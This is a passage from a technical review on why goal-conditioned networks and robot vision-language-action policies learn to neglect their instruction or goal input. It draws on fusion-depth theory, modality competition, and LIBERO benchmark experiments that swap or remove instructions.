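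With plenty of data, the delay does no lasting harm. Unless the goal is fully redundant, the linear network eventually learns both inputs and reaches the best solution. With little data, overfitting can make the delay harmful. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on two 50-dimensional inputs, once with 700 examples and once with 70, which is fewer than the 100 weights a linear predictor needs. With 70 examples, the late-fusion network learned the faster input and then began to fit the noise in that input. The training loss stayed flat while the error on new data rose.

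If training stops when such a network's error on new data is lowest, the network has learned only one input. By the time it has learned both, it has overfitted the first, and it may do worse on new data than a network that never received the second. A network that mixed the inputs in its first layer learned both before it overfitted, so stopping early did not prevent it from learning either one.

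Engineers face the same choice when training policies, and they often keep the version with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations. If those demonstrations contain few conflict cases, that version may come from the unimodal phase. Zhang and colleagues don't test this, since they train no policies, but the conditions are common in robotics because camera images have many dimensions and demonstrations are expensive to collect.

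### Where the inputs meet

A network with early fusion feeds both inputs into the same first layer, so that ŷ = V U x, where x contains the observation and the goal together. This removes the saddles. In the late-fusion network, the goal branch learns slowly partly because its own second-layer weights are tiny. With early fusion, both inputs share the second layer, so learning the observation also enlarges the weights that the goal uses. Zhang and colleagues show that such a network learns both inputs in a single transition. Networks that merge their inputs at an intermediate layer fall in between, and their unimodal phase is longer when fusion happens deeper in the network.

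They tested this on a nonlinear task, in which a five-layer network had to name a handwritten digit from two images of it. Noise corrupted one image in 60% of examples and the other in 20%. The networks learned the cleaner image first. Fully connected networks took 1.30 times as long to reach 50% accuracy on the noisier image as on the cleaner one when fusion was in the first layer, and 6.38 times as long when it was in the last. In convolutional networks, which suit images better, the ratio rose from 1.04 to 2.53, and most of the increase came from the last layers.

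Early fusion removes the delay, but the observation can still get a larger weight than the goal. In the summing example at a correlation of 1, the goal is always exactly half the observation. As with the weighted sum of color and goal signals, the weights grow in proportion to the inputs, here 2 to 1, and end at 1.2 for the observation and 0.6 for the goal. The late-fusion network would end at 1.5 and 0. If the goal then changes while the observation stays the same, the early-fusion network's output changes by 60% of what the rule y = x_A + x_B requires.

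Early fusion can also fail outright. Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on the task y = x_A + XOR(x_B), where x_B is a pair of signs and XOR depends on whether they match. Neither sign alone helps predict XOR. Networks with a separate branch for each input always solved the task, but early-fusion networks could get stuck using only x_A when it varied widely, because their hidden units lined up with the strong linear signal. A goal that takes several steps to interpret is more like the pair of signs than a single number, so mixing the inputs early doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to use the goal.

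### Simplicity, starvation and chance

Neural networks were known to prefer one of several predictive inputs before this theory. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case. When several features each predicted the label perfectly, networks relied only on the simplest. Their classification stayed perfect when the complex features were scrambled, but fell to chance when the simple one was. The pattern held for several kinds of network, on synthetic data and on images. Because the features were fully redundant given each other, this case corresponds to the junction with c = 1.

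A related effect under the log loss is called gradient starvation. The gradient from each example is proportional to the probability that the network still assigns to wrong answers. A feature that makes most predictions confident therefore leaves little gradient for learning the other features. At the junction, the covariance between the goal and the remaining error is 0.5 before training. After the network has learned the color as well as it can, it is 2c(1 − c), which is 0.18 for c = 0.9, 0.0198 for c = 0.99 and 0 for c = 1. This has the same form as the shrinking term in the linear theory, since 1 − ρ² equals 4c(1 − c). Zhang and colleagues also found that their time ratio held for late-fusion networks trained on a logistic loss.

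In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) propose that networks with several inputs are greedy, meaning they come to rely on whichever input they learn from fastest and then stop learning from the others. The networks in the paper have a branch for each input, with connections that pass information between branches. To measure how much an input contributes, the researchers replace the information it sends to the other branch with an average and record the relative drop in accuracy. In a network that recognized hand gestures, doing this for the depth images lowered accuracy by 63%, compared with 1% for the color images.

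They then gave networks the same input twice. Many of the trained networks still relied far more on one copy, but the copy varied between runs, so the imbalance averaged out to about zero. In the linear theory, identical inputs have equal growth rates, so small differences in the initial weights must determine which copy a network relies on more.

Another of their experiments is closer to the case of a neglected goal, because neglecting one input hurt the network's accuracy. They paired each gray handwritten digit with a solid-color image whose color predicted the digit well in training but poorly in validation. A network that received only the gray digit reached 99.1% accuracy, while one that received both reached 45.3%. When the researchers sped up learning from whichever input was lagging, accuracy rose to 91.0%. This is causal evidence that the relative speed of learning from the two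 inputs matters. On the other two datasets, the same treatment raised accuracy by about one percentage point or less, so a strong imbalance does not always reduce accuracy much.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that chance can permanently determine which input a network favors. Their network uses late fusion and a smoothed ReLU that is nearly flat close to zero, so a hidden unit that starts with a slightly better match to its feature grows disproportionately faster. Under their theorem, the trained network classifies every training example correctly, but at least one of its two encoders probably misses features of its input. Even when one input carries a much stronger signal, there is some chance that the network favors the other. This happens separately for each class, so a network may learn some classes from one input and some from the other.

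Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that the losing encoder has an error of at least 1/K for K classes, which is weaker than their description of that encoder as close to random guessing. With 100 classes, the guaranteed error is at least 1%, whereas random guessing would be wrong 99% of the time. The theorem still shows that training can leave some features undiscovered, which is worse than learning them late.

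### Rival accounts of the same imbalance

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of scale to robot data. In an appendix, they analyze a model that is a weighted sum of factors relevant to the task, such as the instruction, and irrelevant ones, such as the camera viewpoint. When all weights are zero, the first gradient on each weight is proportional to the covariance between its factor and the action. Robot datasets combine many smaller collections. If the viewpoints of two collections are further apart, the viewpoint factor varies more, and the initial gradient on its weight grows by about the same proportion. Images differ more between collections than instructions do, and Xing and colleagues hypothesize that this is why policies rely more on visual cues than on text.

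They derive only the first step of training. A linear model trained for long enough would reach the same regression solution whatever its first step, unless the factors were redundant. The comparison also depends on units, because Xing and colleagues measure distances between images and distances between sentences with different sets of pretrained networks, and a policy's own layers can rescale both. Their controlled experiments with robot policies give the hypothesis more support, and are also relevant to how many goals a dataset needs.

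*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) attributes the collapse to interference rather than speed. In its account, some units in the layers that combine the inputs respond to features of several inputs. Such a unit may carry a useful feature of one input together with noise from another. Any weight change that suppresses the noise also damages the useful feature, so training settles on a compromise in which the noisy input contributes almost nothing. The paper traces these shared units to gradient updates that span only a few directions.

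Zhang and colleagues argue that sharing layers between the two inputs helps the weaker one, because the stronger one has already enlarged those layers' weights, while Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that shared units suppress the weaker input. Both effects could occur in one network, and the XOR task shows that sharing can hurt even in a very small one. The difference would matter for a policy with a noisy goal, such as a loosely worded instruction.

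The input that a network learns fastest can also be the one that generalizes worst. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, Burenko and Vetrov (2026) paired images of the same class, drawing one image in each pair from a much smaller pool. Networks fitted the small pool quickly and learned less that generalized to new images. A late-fusion network outperformed a network that used only the better input only when the two pools were nearly equal in size, and then only slightly. With the same total number of parameters, averaging the outputs of separately trained networks worked better than several methods designed to balance the inputs.

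That remedy is of little use for most goal-conditioned policies. With paired images, separate networks can each make a sensible guess because either image is enough to predict the class. A goal-conditioned policy usually needs both inputs, since the instruction "fetch the milk" doesn't give the milk's location and an image of the table doesn't show that milk is wanted.

### Evidence from policies

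The closest test in robot control concerns two parts of the observation: camera images and proprioception, the robot's readings of its own gripper position and opening. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) used behavior cloning to train policies on both inputs, and these performed 15.8% worse than policies trained on images alone. The researchers then had an image-only policy assemble two parts in simulation and, for ten time steps, replaced its actions with those of the policy that had both inputs. This made little difference while the arm was moving steadily forward, but it noticeably hurt performance when the arm had to find the base or fit the parts together, which requires vision.

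Lu and colleagues explain this with the gradient on the vision branch, which has the error of the combined prediction as a factor, so little gradient reaches that branch once proprioception has reduced the error. This explains how learning from one input can slow learning from another, but not which input the network learns to use first. Lu and colleagues argue that proprioception comes first because it gives a compact signal, while the matching changes in an image may amount to a few pixels. They scaled down the gradient on the proprioception branch at moments when the arm was likely to be changing its motion. The resulting policies outperformed both image-only policies and policies trained with random masking of proprioception. As in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, changing how the network learned changed which input it used.

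Here the policy neglected vision, which is itself an observation, so the result does not show that policies generally favor observations over goals. A command such as "turn left" is as compact as a gripper reading, and if compactness decided the order, policies should learn commands first. A better explanation may be how well an input predicts the action by itself. When all demonstrations start from the same gripper position, the current position is a strong predictor of the next movement. The instruction "fetch the milk" barely helps predict whether to move left or right if the milk is equally often on either side, and in the linear theory its covariance with the direction of movement is zero. A nonlinear network can use the instruction, but only together with features that locate the milk, so the goal has little effect on the loss until the network has learned those features. This argument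 is an inference from the theory, and it applies more to goals that name objects or places than to goals that name actions.

Goal images show the same dependence. In *ViNT*, Shah, Sridhar and colleagues (2023) trained a navigation policy from random weights to drive toward the place shown in a photograph. When a separate encoder processed the goal photograph, the policy performed poorly, "often ignoring the goal entirely". They suspected that the useful information is the difference between the current view and the goal, which neither image contains alone. Their final policy therefore stacks the two images and feeds them to one encoder, with another encoder for the current and past views.

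The repair fits the theory of fusion depth, but it also fits the simpler explanation that two separately compressed images are hard to compare. Results from *NoMaD* (2023), a diffusion-based navigation policy, suggest that combining the images early is not enough. A convolutional network that did so performed better than one that combined them late, but it still had difficulty acting on the goal. *PIG-Nav* (2025), a later navigation policy, feeds small patches of both images into one transformer so that it can compare their low-level features directly.

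### What changes in a pretrained model

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) differ from these networks in their loss, their starting weights and the way they combine inputs. The difference in loss matters least. Flow matching minimizes a squared error, and VLAs that predict actions as discrete tokens use a log loss, which has similar early training dynamics.

The starting weights matter more, because the derivation assumes that both branches begin close to zero. In a VLA, the layers that process language have already learned useful features, and often only the action expert starts from random weights. In the goal branch's equations, this means a large U_B and a small V_B. The second layer then begins to grow at once, so the saddle no longer delays learning. The covariance e_B still shrinks as the network learns to predict the action from the observation, so a weakly informative instruction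 would remain slow to learn. Pretraining should therefore shorten the delay without removing its main cause.

Two sources bear on this prediction. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) argues, from a simplified model of the data, that the state of the encoders at the start of joint training affects how strongly the inputs compete. The other is Xu and colleagues' claim about action experts that start from random weights. It concerns models with pretrained language features, so good language features alone are not enough.

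The pretrained language features may also deteriorate during training. Fang and colleagues suggest that robot data give a model too little practice with language to preserve what it learned in pretraining. *AEGIS* (2026) finds that the 20 strongest gradient directions carry more than 92% of the gradient's energy for a flow-matching action loss, against about 38% for a loss on answering questions about images. Training on actions thus pushes the pretrained weights hard in a few directions. This could damage language features, but the measurement does not show that it does.

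Unequal gradients are also an unreliable sign of neglect in pretrained models. *Reassessing Global Gradient-Norm Imbalance in BLIP Fine-Tuning Across Physical Domains* (2026) reports that reducing the gap between the gradients of an image-captioning model's language and vision parts did not consistently predict better captions. The experiments included a control that forced the two gradients to be equal at every step.

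The hardest difference to assess is how VLAs combine their inputs. Image and instruction tokens usually enter the same transformer, and if that counts as early fusion, the linear theory predicts little delay. But the image has often already passed through its own deep vision encoder, and a separate action expert may read the result. The instruction can affect the action only if attention, the mechanism by which tokens exchange information, carries it to the layers that produce the action. Attention weights multiply the features they pass on, much as V_B multiplies U_B, so a delay could arise inside a transformer too. This is an analogy, and Zhang and colleagues do not analyze attention.

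*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) says it is still unclear how visual shortcuts enter a VLA's computation of actions, but its training method indirectly tests the idea that the image and the instruction compete to reduce the same error. An additional loss keeps shifting the visual features that reveal which task the robot is doing, which makes them unreliable predictors of the action without removing information from the image. The relative influence of language then rises. Competition would produce this result, because a slower fit to the image leaves more error that the instruction can help reduce.

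## Goals that can be inferred from the scene

A policy can use the image in place of the instruction only if the image helps predict the demonstrator's goal, and that depends on how people collected the data. An image of a junction doesn't show which route the driver intends to take, but when an operator repeats one task in one scene, the image is enough to predict the task.

### Driving commands

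In tests by Codevilla and colleagues, their driving network used its goal, a command it received alongside the camera image, most of the time. They remarked only that nothing forces the network to use the command. The network nevertheless has a reputation as an early policy that ignored its goal. *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (2019) credits them with finding that a network often ignores the command, which is a stronger claim than theirs.

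Codevilla and colleagues trained driving policies on two hours of human driving in one simulated town and scored each policy on 50 trips of at least a kilometer. A policy without commands completed 20% of the trips, while one that received the command as an extra input completed 78%. A third policy used the command to switch between separate sets of output layers, one per command, and completed 88%. In a second town that supplied no training data, the three policies completed 26%, 52% and 64%. The researchers also drove a one-fifth-scale truck along a residential route with 14 intersections. The policy with the command as an extra input missed 11.1% of the turns, and the one that used it as a switch missed none. A turn counted as missed only if the truck also failed a second attempt.

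The training encouraged the network to use the command. Drivers pressed a button to indicate their intended turn as they approached a junction, and each training batch held equal numbers of examples for each command. Turns are rare in ordinary driving, so balancing the batches raised the share of examples in which the command mattered.

Another of their policies received an arrow pointing to the destination instead of a command, and completed only 24% of the trips. That is barely different from the success rate of the policy with no goal, but this car eventually left the road while cutting straight across towards its destination, so it was using its goal badly rather than ignoring it.

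The switched design could make a policy follow even a redundant command. At the junction with colored walls and c = 1, the layers for "left" would train only on left turns, so they could learn to turn left whatever the wall color, and the policy would then follow a swapped command. With the same design on a robot arm, however, if every demonstration of "fetch the milk" came from one table with the milk in one spot, the layers for that instruction could learn to reach for that spot wherever the milk was. Codevilla and colleagues tested neither situation, but some recent robot policies fail in the second way.

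### Training without the instruction

Lian and colleagues attribute the neglect of language to scenes that nearly determine their instructions. To measure how well a policy can do from the scene alone, they trained QwenGR00T, a VLA built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, with the instruction masked throughout, and compared it with the same model trained normally. On 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, the model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials and the normal one in 47.8%.

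They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, whose four groups of tasks differ in how much the instruction adds to what the scene shows. Xie and Alanwar (2026) describe these groups in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* In the Object group, each target comes with its own set of surrounding objects, so the layout predicts the task. In the Spatial group, ten tasks share one goal and differ only in where things start. In the Goal group, a single scene supports ten different tasks. According to Lian and colleagues, each scene in the fourth group, Long, corresponds to one task.

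The goal-blind model matched the normal one on Object, with a success rate of 99.6% against 98.8%, and came close on Long (86.0% against 92.0%) and Spatial (90.2% against 97.8%). It still failed more than four times as often as the normal model on Spatial, so the instruction helped a little there. On Goal, its success rate was 9.8% against 97.4%. A policy that always did the same one of the ten tasks would score about 10%.

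Recordings from physical robots are less extreme. On two such datasets, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, the goal-blind model reached an action loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the normal model. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, and the scene evidently predicts much of the action, but the goal-blind loss is over 60% higher. This gap is only a rough guide to how much information the instructions add, because both trained networks may fall short of the best possible policies. It still suggests that the instructions in these datasets are informative to some degree.

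The goal-blind model succeeded in nearly 0% of trials in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the recordings. Lian and colleagues take this as their main evidence of a visual shortcut. They suspect that lighting or background features predicted the action in the recordings but would not carry over to the simulator. The normal QwenGR00T, however, succeeded in 55.2% of trials there. If it had learned the same mapping from images to actions, it should have failed too. The results therefore show that a policy can fit real recordings fairly well through visual cues that do not transfer, but also that this model learned something more when it received instructions.

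Goal-blind training tests the data by measuring how well the rest of the input predicts the recorded actions. The 99.6% score on Object means that the instruction was unnecessary there. This test cannot show whether a network trained with the instruction learned to depend on it.

### Taking the instruction away at test time

Fang and colleagues tested models without the instructions they had been trained with. The table shows their results alongside those from Lian and colleagues' goal-blind training. With instructions, all four models succeeded in at least 85% of trials in every group.

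| Model and condition | Object (%) | Spatial (%) | Long (%) | Goal (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwenGR00T, trained without instructions | 99.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 | 9.8 | 71.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, instructions removed at test | 98.2 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 | 69.1 |
| π₀.₅, instructions removed at test | 56.6 | 68.2 | 71.6 | 10.2 | 51.7 |
| π₀, instructions removed at test | 26.8 | 28.0 | 15.6 | 3.4 | 18.5 |

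A high score with an empty instruction means that the trained policy did not need the words. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, behaves almost exactly like a model that never received any. A low score is harder to interpret. On Object, the scene is enough to score 99.6%, so missing information cannot explain π₀'s 26.8%. Either π₀ had learned to rely on the words, or the empty instruction disrupted its computation because it had not appeared in training.

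Xie and Alanwar's experiments help separate these explanations. They degraded the instruction in steps, down to gibberish and an empty string, and recorded which task the robot completed. In the Goal scene, both OpenVLA-OFT and π₀.₅ carried out one default task, such as turning on the stove, when the instruction was unreadable, so unfamiliar text did not stop either arm from working. On the Object tasks, however, unreadable text lowered π₀.₅'s success rate to 62–72%, while OpenVLA-OFT stayed at 97% or above.

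They then gave π₀.₅ instructions from other training tasks, which were familiar but did not belong to the scene. On Object, it completed the newly instructed task in 28% of trials, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. The familiar instructions sometimes redirected the robot, so the words do influence π₀.₅, and its losses under an empty instruction are not only a reaction to strange input. The trials in which it completed neither task suggest that unfamiliarity also matters, because the instruction and the scene had never occurred together. No comparable experiment settles whether the same is true of π₀.

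A readable command with no content, such as "do something", might be a gentler test. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π₀ with an added steering method succeeds in 96.2% of Object trials and 5.4% of Goal trials when given such a command. The method changes the policy, so the contrast with 26.8% does not show how plain π₀ would respond to the same words.

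Training on empty instructions would make them familiar to the policy, but it also gives the policy practice at inferring the task from the scene. This practice made the neglect of language worse when Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π₀.₅ while randomly dropping the instruction. When they then asked for new objects in familiar scenes, the gripper touched the named object in 9.5% of trials and the object from the scene's usual task in 89.3%, compared with 39.3% and 61.3% for the ordinary π₀.₅. This happened even though they ran the model with a procedure meant to amplify the effect of language.

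In an earlier study, *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) blanked the instructions to OpenVLA-OFT and reported a marked drop only on Long, which they attribute to longer tasks needing more guidance. Fang and colleagues, using the same model, instead found the collapse on Goal and 85.0% success on Long, and Xie and Alanwar also found it on Goal. The fact that Goal's tasks share a single scene explains the later pattern better than task length does.

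### New instructions in familiar scenes

Neither kind of goal-blind test shows what a policy does when the instruction and the scene disagree, so experimenters also need conflict cases. Fei and colleagues tried these after noticing that rewording the instructions hurt success less than almost any other change they made. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero. The robots tended to carry out the original task, because the policies that had seemed to tolerate new wording were ignoring the words.

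Fang and colleagues tested VLAs with new instructions on a larger set of such cases, called LIBERO-CF, which has 50 instructions with 50 trials each. Averaged over its four groups, π₀.₅ completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the scene's original task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% and the original in 78.6%, and π₀ did so in 9.6% and 45.0%. π₀ had seemed the most dependent on language when the instruction was missing, but it still did the original task far more often than the new one. A policy may therefore need a normal instruction to function and still not follow it.

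The same architecture can learn to follow its instructions or ignore them, depending on the scenes in its training data. Xie and Alanwar trained one OpenVLA-OFT policy on both kinds of scene. When they swapped its instructions, it completed the newly instructed task in 98% of trials in the Goal scene, where only the words identified the task, but in 0% of trials in the Object scenes, where the layout identified it.

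Fang and colleagues also reproduced the imbalance on a physical arm. For each scene, they fine-tuned π₀.₅ on 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each of two others. In a scene with cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, where most demonstrations targeted the Coke, the arm went for the correct can in 19 of 20 trials that asked for Sprite or Fanta. In a scene with three identical cups, where most demonstrations targeted the middle one, the arm took the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials that asked for the left cup and 7 of 10 that asked for the right. The data were equally imbalanced in both scenes, so the imbalance alone does not determine how much a policy neglects the instruction. The difference plausibly arose because pretraining had taught the model to link "Fanta" to an orange can more firmly than "left" to a position.

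A policy can also infer from the scene when to stop. After training to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, π₀.₅ frequently added the banana even when the instruction mentioned only the apple.

To see whether the original target was drawing the arm away from the named object, Fang and colleagues removed that target from the scenes in one group. Averaged over the three models, contact with the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4% of trials and success from 20.0% to 40.0%. Success for π₀.₅ rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so it could already do many of the new tasks but had been acting on the wrong object. The gains may also have other causes. With one object fewer, an arm that chose at random would touch the right one more often, and the altered scene resembles the training scene less, which may weaken any habit tied to that scene.

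A policy may still reach for an object after it has been removed. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing but kept the instruction to pick it up. The arm moved to the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on empty space. In another trial, they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, and the arm picked up the salad dressing as usual. The policy seemed to respond to the scene as a whole and replay the movement associated with it.

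### When the instruction stands in for the image

A policy can also fail in the opposite way, by inferring from the instruction what it should infer from the image. The loss identity equally allows this. If every demonstration of "pick up the soup" reaches to the same spot, the instruction already predicts most of the movement, and seeing where the soup is adds little to the prediction.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six VLAs on five tasks from the Object group and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, they kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five models closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 trials, and never on the object itself. The sixth, π₀.₅, closed it at the old position in 121 of 200 trials and on the moved object in 42.

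That test cannot show whether the arm went to the old place because of the scene or because of the instruction, since both are associated with it. So they also kept the scene and requested a different object, which was not in its training position. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA each went to the place of the scene's usual task in all 100 trials, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200. But π₀ went to the place where the newly requested object had stood during training in 197 of 200 trials, π₀-FAST in 191 and π₀.₅ in 157. Zhang, Li and colleagues call this second behavior an instruction shortcut.

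The goal input affects the actions of these three models, because a new instruction sends the arm somewhere else. But the arm goes to a remembered location, so someone who asked for the soup would still not get it. The models would pass a test that checks only whether the action changes, but fail one that checks whether the arm touched the right object.

The instruction shortcut may also explain some of the neglect in LIBERO-CF. Each task in the Object group keeps its target at one of two fixed spots, so many pairs of tasks share a spot. If a scene's usual target is the butter and someone asks for the soup, a policy that reaches for the soup's remembered spot may grab the butter. Fang and colleagues would count that as doing the old task. In their Object group, π₀ touched the usual target in 59.4% of trials and the named one in 6.0%, but we can't tell from these figures how often it was heading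 for a remembered spot.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also showed that π₀.₅ had located the moved object, since attention from the object's name to the image followed the object to its new position. The instruction can influence the action by two routes. The parts of the network that process the image can read the instruction and pass on a combined result, or the parts that produce the action can read the words directly. The researchers blocked each route in turn and repeated the 200 trials with moved objects, not counting gripper closes that a remembered location could explain. The unaltered model reached the object in 29 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the model with the direct route blocked still reached the target in 199 of 200 trials.

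These interventions give causal evidence that finding the soup and recalling its usual place are competing uses of the same instruction inside one model. In training, both lead to the same movement, so the loss doesn't favor either. When the soup is moved, they lead to different movements, and the policy usually goes to the remembered place.

Increasing the instruction's influence does not always help. Fang and colleagues' guidance procedure amplifies the difference between the actions a model predicts with and without the instruction. Zhang, Li and colleagues applied it to π₀.₅ in scenes where objects had been moved. It helped the arm reach the orange juice, but reduced its reaches to the alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50 trials. In most of the soup trials, the arm closed on the butter, which was now in the soup's usual place.

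Vision still partly guides these movements. When Zhang, Li and colleagues moved objects in the Goal scene by less than 20 cm, π₀.₅ reached them in every trial and π₀ in 42.5%. When the objects were moved more than 30 cm, π₀.₅ reached them in 24% of trials and π₀ in none. These results suggest that the instruction selects a familiar movement, which camera input can correct only when the object has moved a short distance.

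### Why the models differ

All these models trained on LIBERO demonstrations with the same links between scenes and tasks, yet OpenVLA-OFT follows the scene, π₀ uses the instruction to choose a remembered place to move to, and π₀.₅ does some of both. Fang and colleagues attribute the variation to architecture, training strategy and action representation. Their comparison cannot separate these factors because the models differ in all three. OpenVLA-OFT has seven billion parameters and predicts its actions by regression. The two π models have about three billion and use flow matching, and π₀.₅ was also pretrained on non-robot data.

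The same architecture can perform differently depending on its training set. Xie and Alanwar found that an OpenVLA-OFT policy trained only on the Spatial group succeeded in 61–64% of Spatial trials with unreadable instructions, while one trained on all four groups succeeded in 82–86%. Fang and colleagues got 83.2% with a model trained on all four. A single model's results can also vary across tasks. X-VLA, a smaller model that Fang and colleagues also tested, completed the new task in 47.6% of the long conflict cases and the old one in 9.1%, but in the Object conflict cases it completed the new task in none and the old one in 50.2%.

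Pretraining accounts for part of the difference within the π family. Zhang, Li and colleagues traced the attention from object names back through each model's training. All three π models started from the same vision-language model, in which this attention follows the named object when it moves. After pretraining on robot data, the attention still followed the object in π₀.₅, but no longer did in π₀ and π₀-FAST. Fine-tuning on the same LIBERO demonstrations did not remove this difference. A policy's ability to find a named object in a new place may therefore be largely determined before it sees the scenes in which researchers test it.

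Xie and Alanwar tried to create neglect deliberately. They fine-tuned the base OpenVLA model on the Goal scene, where instructions matter, but painted a small colored square in the corner of every training image, with one color for each of the ten tasks. The image now determined the instruction completely, as the wall color does in the junction with c = 1. This redundancy was not enough to make the policy ignore the instructions. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the policy completed the instructed task in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. When the instructions were unreadable, it completed the task that the square indicated in only 7–8% of trials, so it had hardly learned to use the square.

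Their explanation is that the instruction had a head start. The base model could already process instructions, so the words fitted the data before the square had any effect on the loss. This agrees with the account in which one input reduces the error before the network has learned to use the other. In the Object scenes, they argue, the layout has the head start because the vision encoder already represents it. The experiment used one small cue and about 15,000 steps of fine-tuning that adjusted relatively few weights, so a larger cue or longer training might have given a different result. It does show that the goal input can still control the policy when the goal can be fully inferred from the scene.

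### Where benchmarks and newer models stand

Ordinary benchmark scores don't show this, because the original LIBERO tests a policy on its training tasks with slightly different starting positions. In a November 2026 comparison by Zhang, Li and colleagues, π₀.₅ succeeded in 96.7% of the original LIBERO trials. On the LIBERO-PRO tasks that keep the scene but change the request, it succeeded in 29.6% of trials and OpenVLA-OFT in 9.7%. The best of the ten policies on these tasks, trained with the method from *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, succeeded in 37.1%. It also did best when objects moved and the instruction stayed the same, with 46.1%.

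Scores on paraphrased instructions are a poor substitute for these tests. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compares recent models on several benchmarks, and the model with the highest average on LIBERO-Plus, at 85.31%, ranks only fourth on a set of paraphrased instructions. Paraphrasing leaves the task unchanged, so it doesn't hurt a policy that ignores its instruction when the task can be inferred from the scene. A policy can therefore rank high on such a test whether it understands language well or not at all.

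Newer models train on more varied instructions. *π0.7* (2026) describes a successor to π₀.₅ and evaluates it on language following, among other abilities. Physical Intelligence, which develops the π models, reports "early signs" that π₀.₇ can follow prompts for new tasks. Its staff asked the robot to operate kitchen appliances for which they had collected no demonstrations of the task, and coached it in words as it worked. *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the company credits the training recipe more than the architecture. A policy that ignored its prompts could not have followed this coaching, so the tests are evidence that π₀.₇ uses language. However, they do not put a new request in a scene that the model associates with an old task, where its predecessors ignored the request and did the old task.

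## Too few goals per situation

A policy can learn to ignore its goal input even when the dataset contains thousands of different goals. If each scene occurs with only one goal, the policy can infer the goal from the scene. Policies learn to use the goal input from states in which demonstrators pursued several goals, and large robot datasets often contain few such states.

### Total and per-state diversity

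Suppose robots record one drive through each of 1,000 junctions, turning left at half and right at the other half. The two goals are equally common, so the total diversity H(G) is 1 bit (0.693 nats). But each junction looks different and always comes with the same goal, so the per-state diversity H(G|S) is zero, and a policy that memorizes the turn for each junction fits the data perfectly. Now suppose the robots drive through only 500 junctions, turning left once and right once at each. The number of demonstrations and the total diversity stay the same, but H(G|S) rises to 1 bit, and a policy that ignores its goal is wrong on half the turns.

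Per-state diversity is also the upper limit on the action-goal information, so it limits how much a policy can gain by reading its goal. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure it for robot benchmarks as the uncertainty about the task that remains once the initial scene is known. If scene s supports K_s tasks out of K in total, and every task has equally many demonstrations, it equals

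Σ_s (K_s / K) log₂ K_s.

By this measure, LIBERO's four groups of tasks score 0.88 bits. Of this, 0.83 bits come from the ten tasks that share the Goal scene, the group where goal-blind policies failed. Guo and colleagues' own benchmark scores 3.78 bits, with 75 tasks in six scenes, four of which support 16 tasks each. The two benchmarks are much closer in total diversity, with 5.3 bits for LIBERO's 40 tasks and 6.2 bits for the other's 75.

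A policy trained on the benchmark with many tasks per scene needs its instruction. On tasks about spatial relations, such as taking the object to the left of another, π₀.₅ chose the right target 99.1% of the time with the instruction and 16.0% with an empty one. Without the instruction it completed 6.3% of the tasks, which is what a policy would score by always doing the same one of sixteen. By contrast, *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports that removing the instruction raised success by about 2.7 percentage points on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark where each scene identifies its task.

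Combining datasets increases total diversity but may barely increase the diversity of goals in each state. Open X-Embodiment pools over a million robot episodes from many laboratories. Xing and colleagues counted 182,158 tasks in it, of which only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset, and most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks. Each sub-dataset has its own cameras, tables and backgrounds, so an image's appearance can narrow the possible goals to a handful. Xing and colleagues asked three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three consistently carried out "pick up the coke", a task from another.

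### Mutually exclusive tasks

Researchers in meta-learning had already run into this problem. Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. For each task, the network receives labeled examples D, called the task data, and must predict the label y* of a new input x*. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) observe in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* that if x* alone reveals which training task it belongs to, the network can memorize the answers to all the tasks and ignore D.

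They define complete memorization as

I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ) = 0,

where ŷ* is the network's prediction and θ its learned weights. Once the input is known, the prediction carries no information about the task data. This does harm when the true label does depend on D, so that I(y*; D | x*) is much larger than I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ). With the goal in place of D, the state in place of x* and the action in place of the label, I(y*; D | x*) becomes the action-goal information, and complete memorization becomes neglect of the goal.

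The definition can detect neglect only in states that occur with more than one goal. At the junction with colored walls and c = 1, each wall color occurs with only one goal, so even a policy that always obeys its goal has zero information between its action and the goal given the state.

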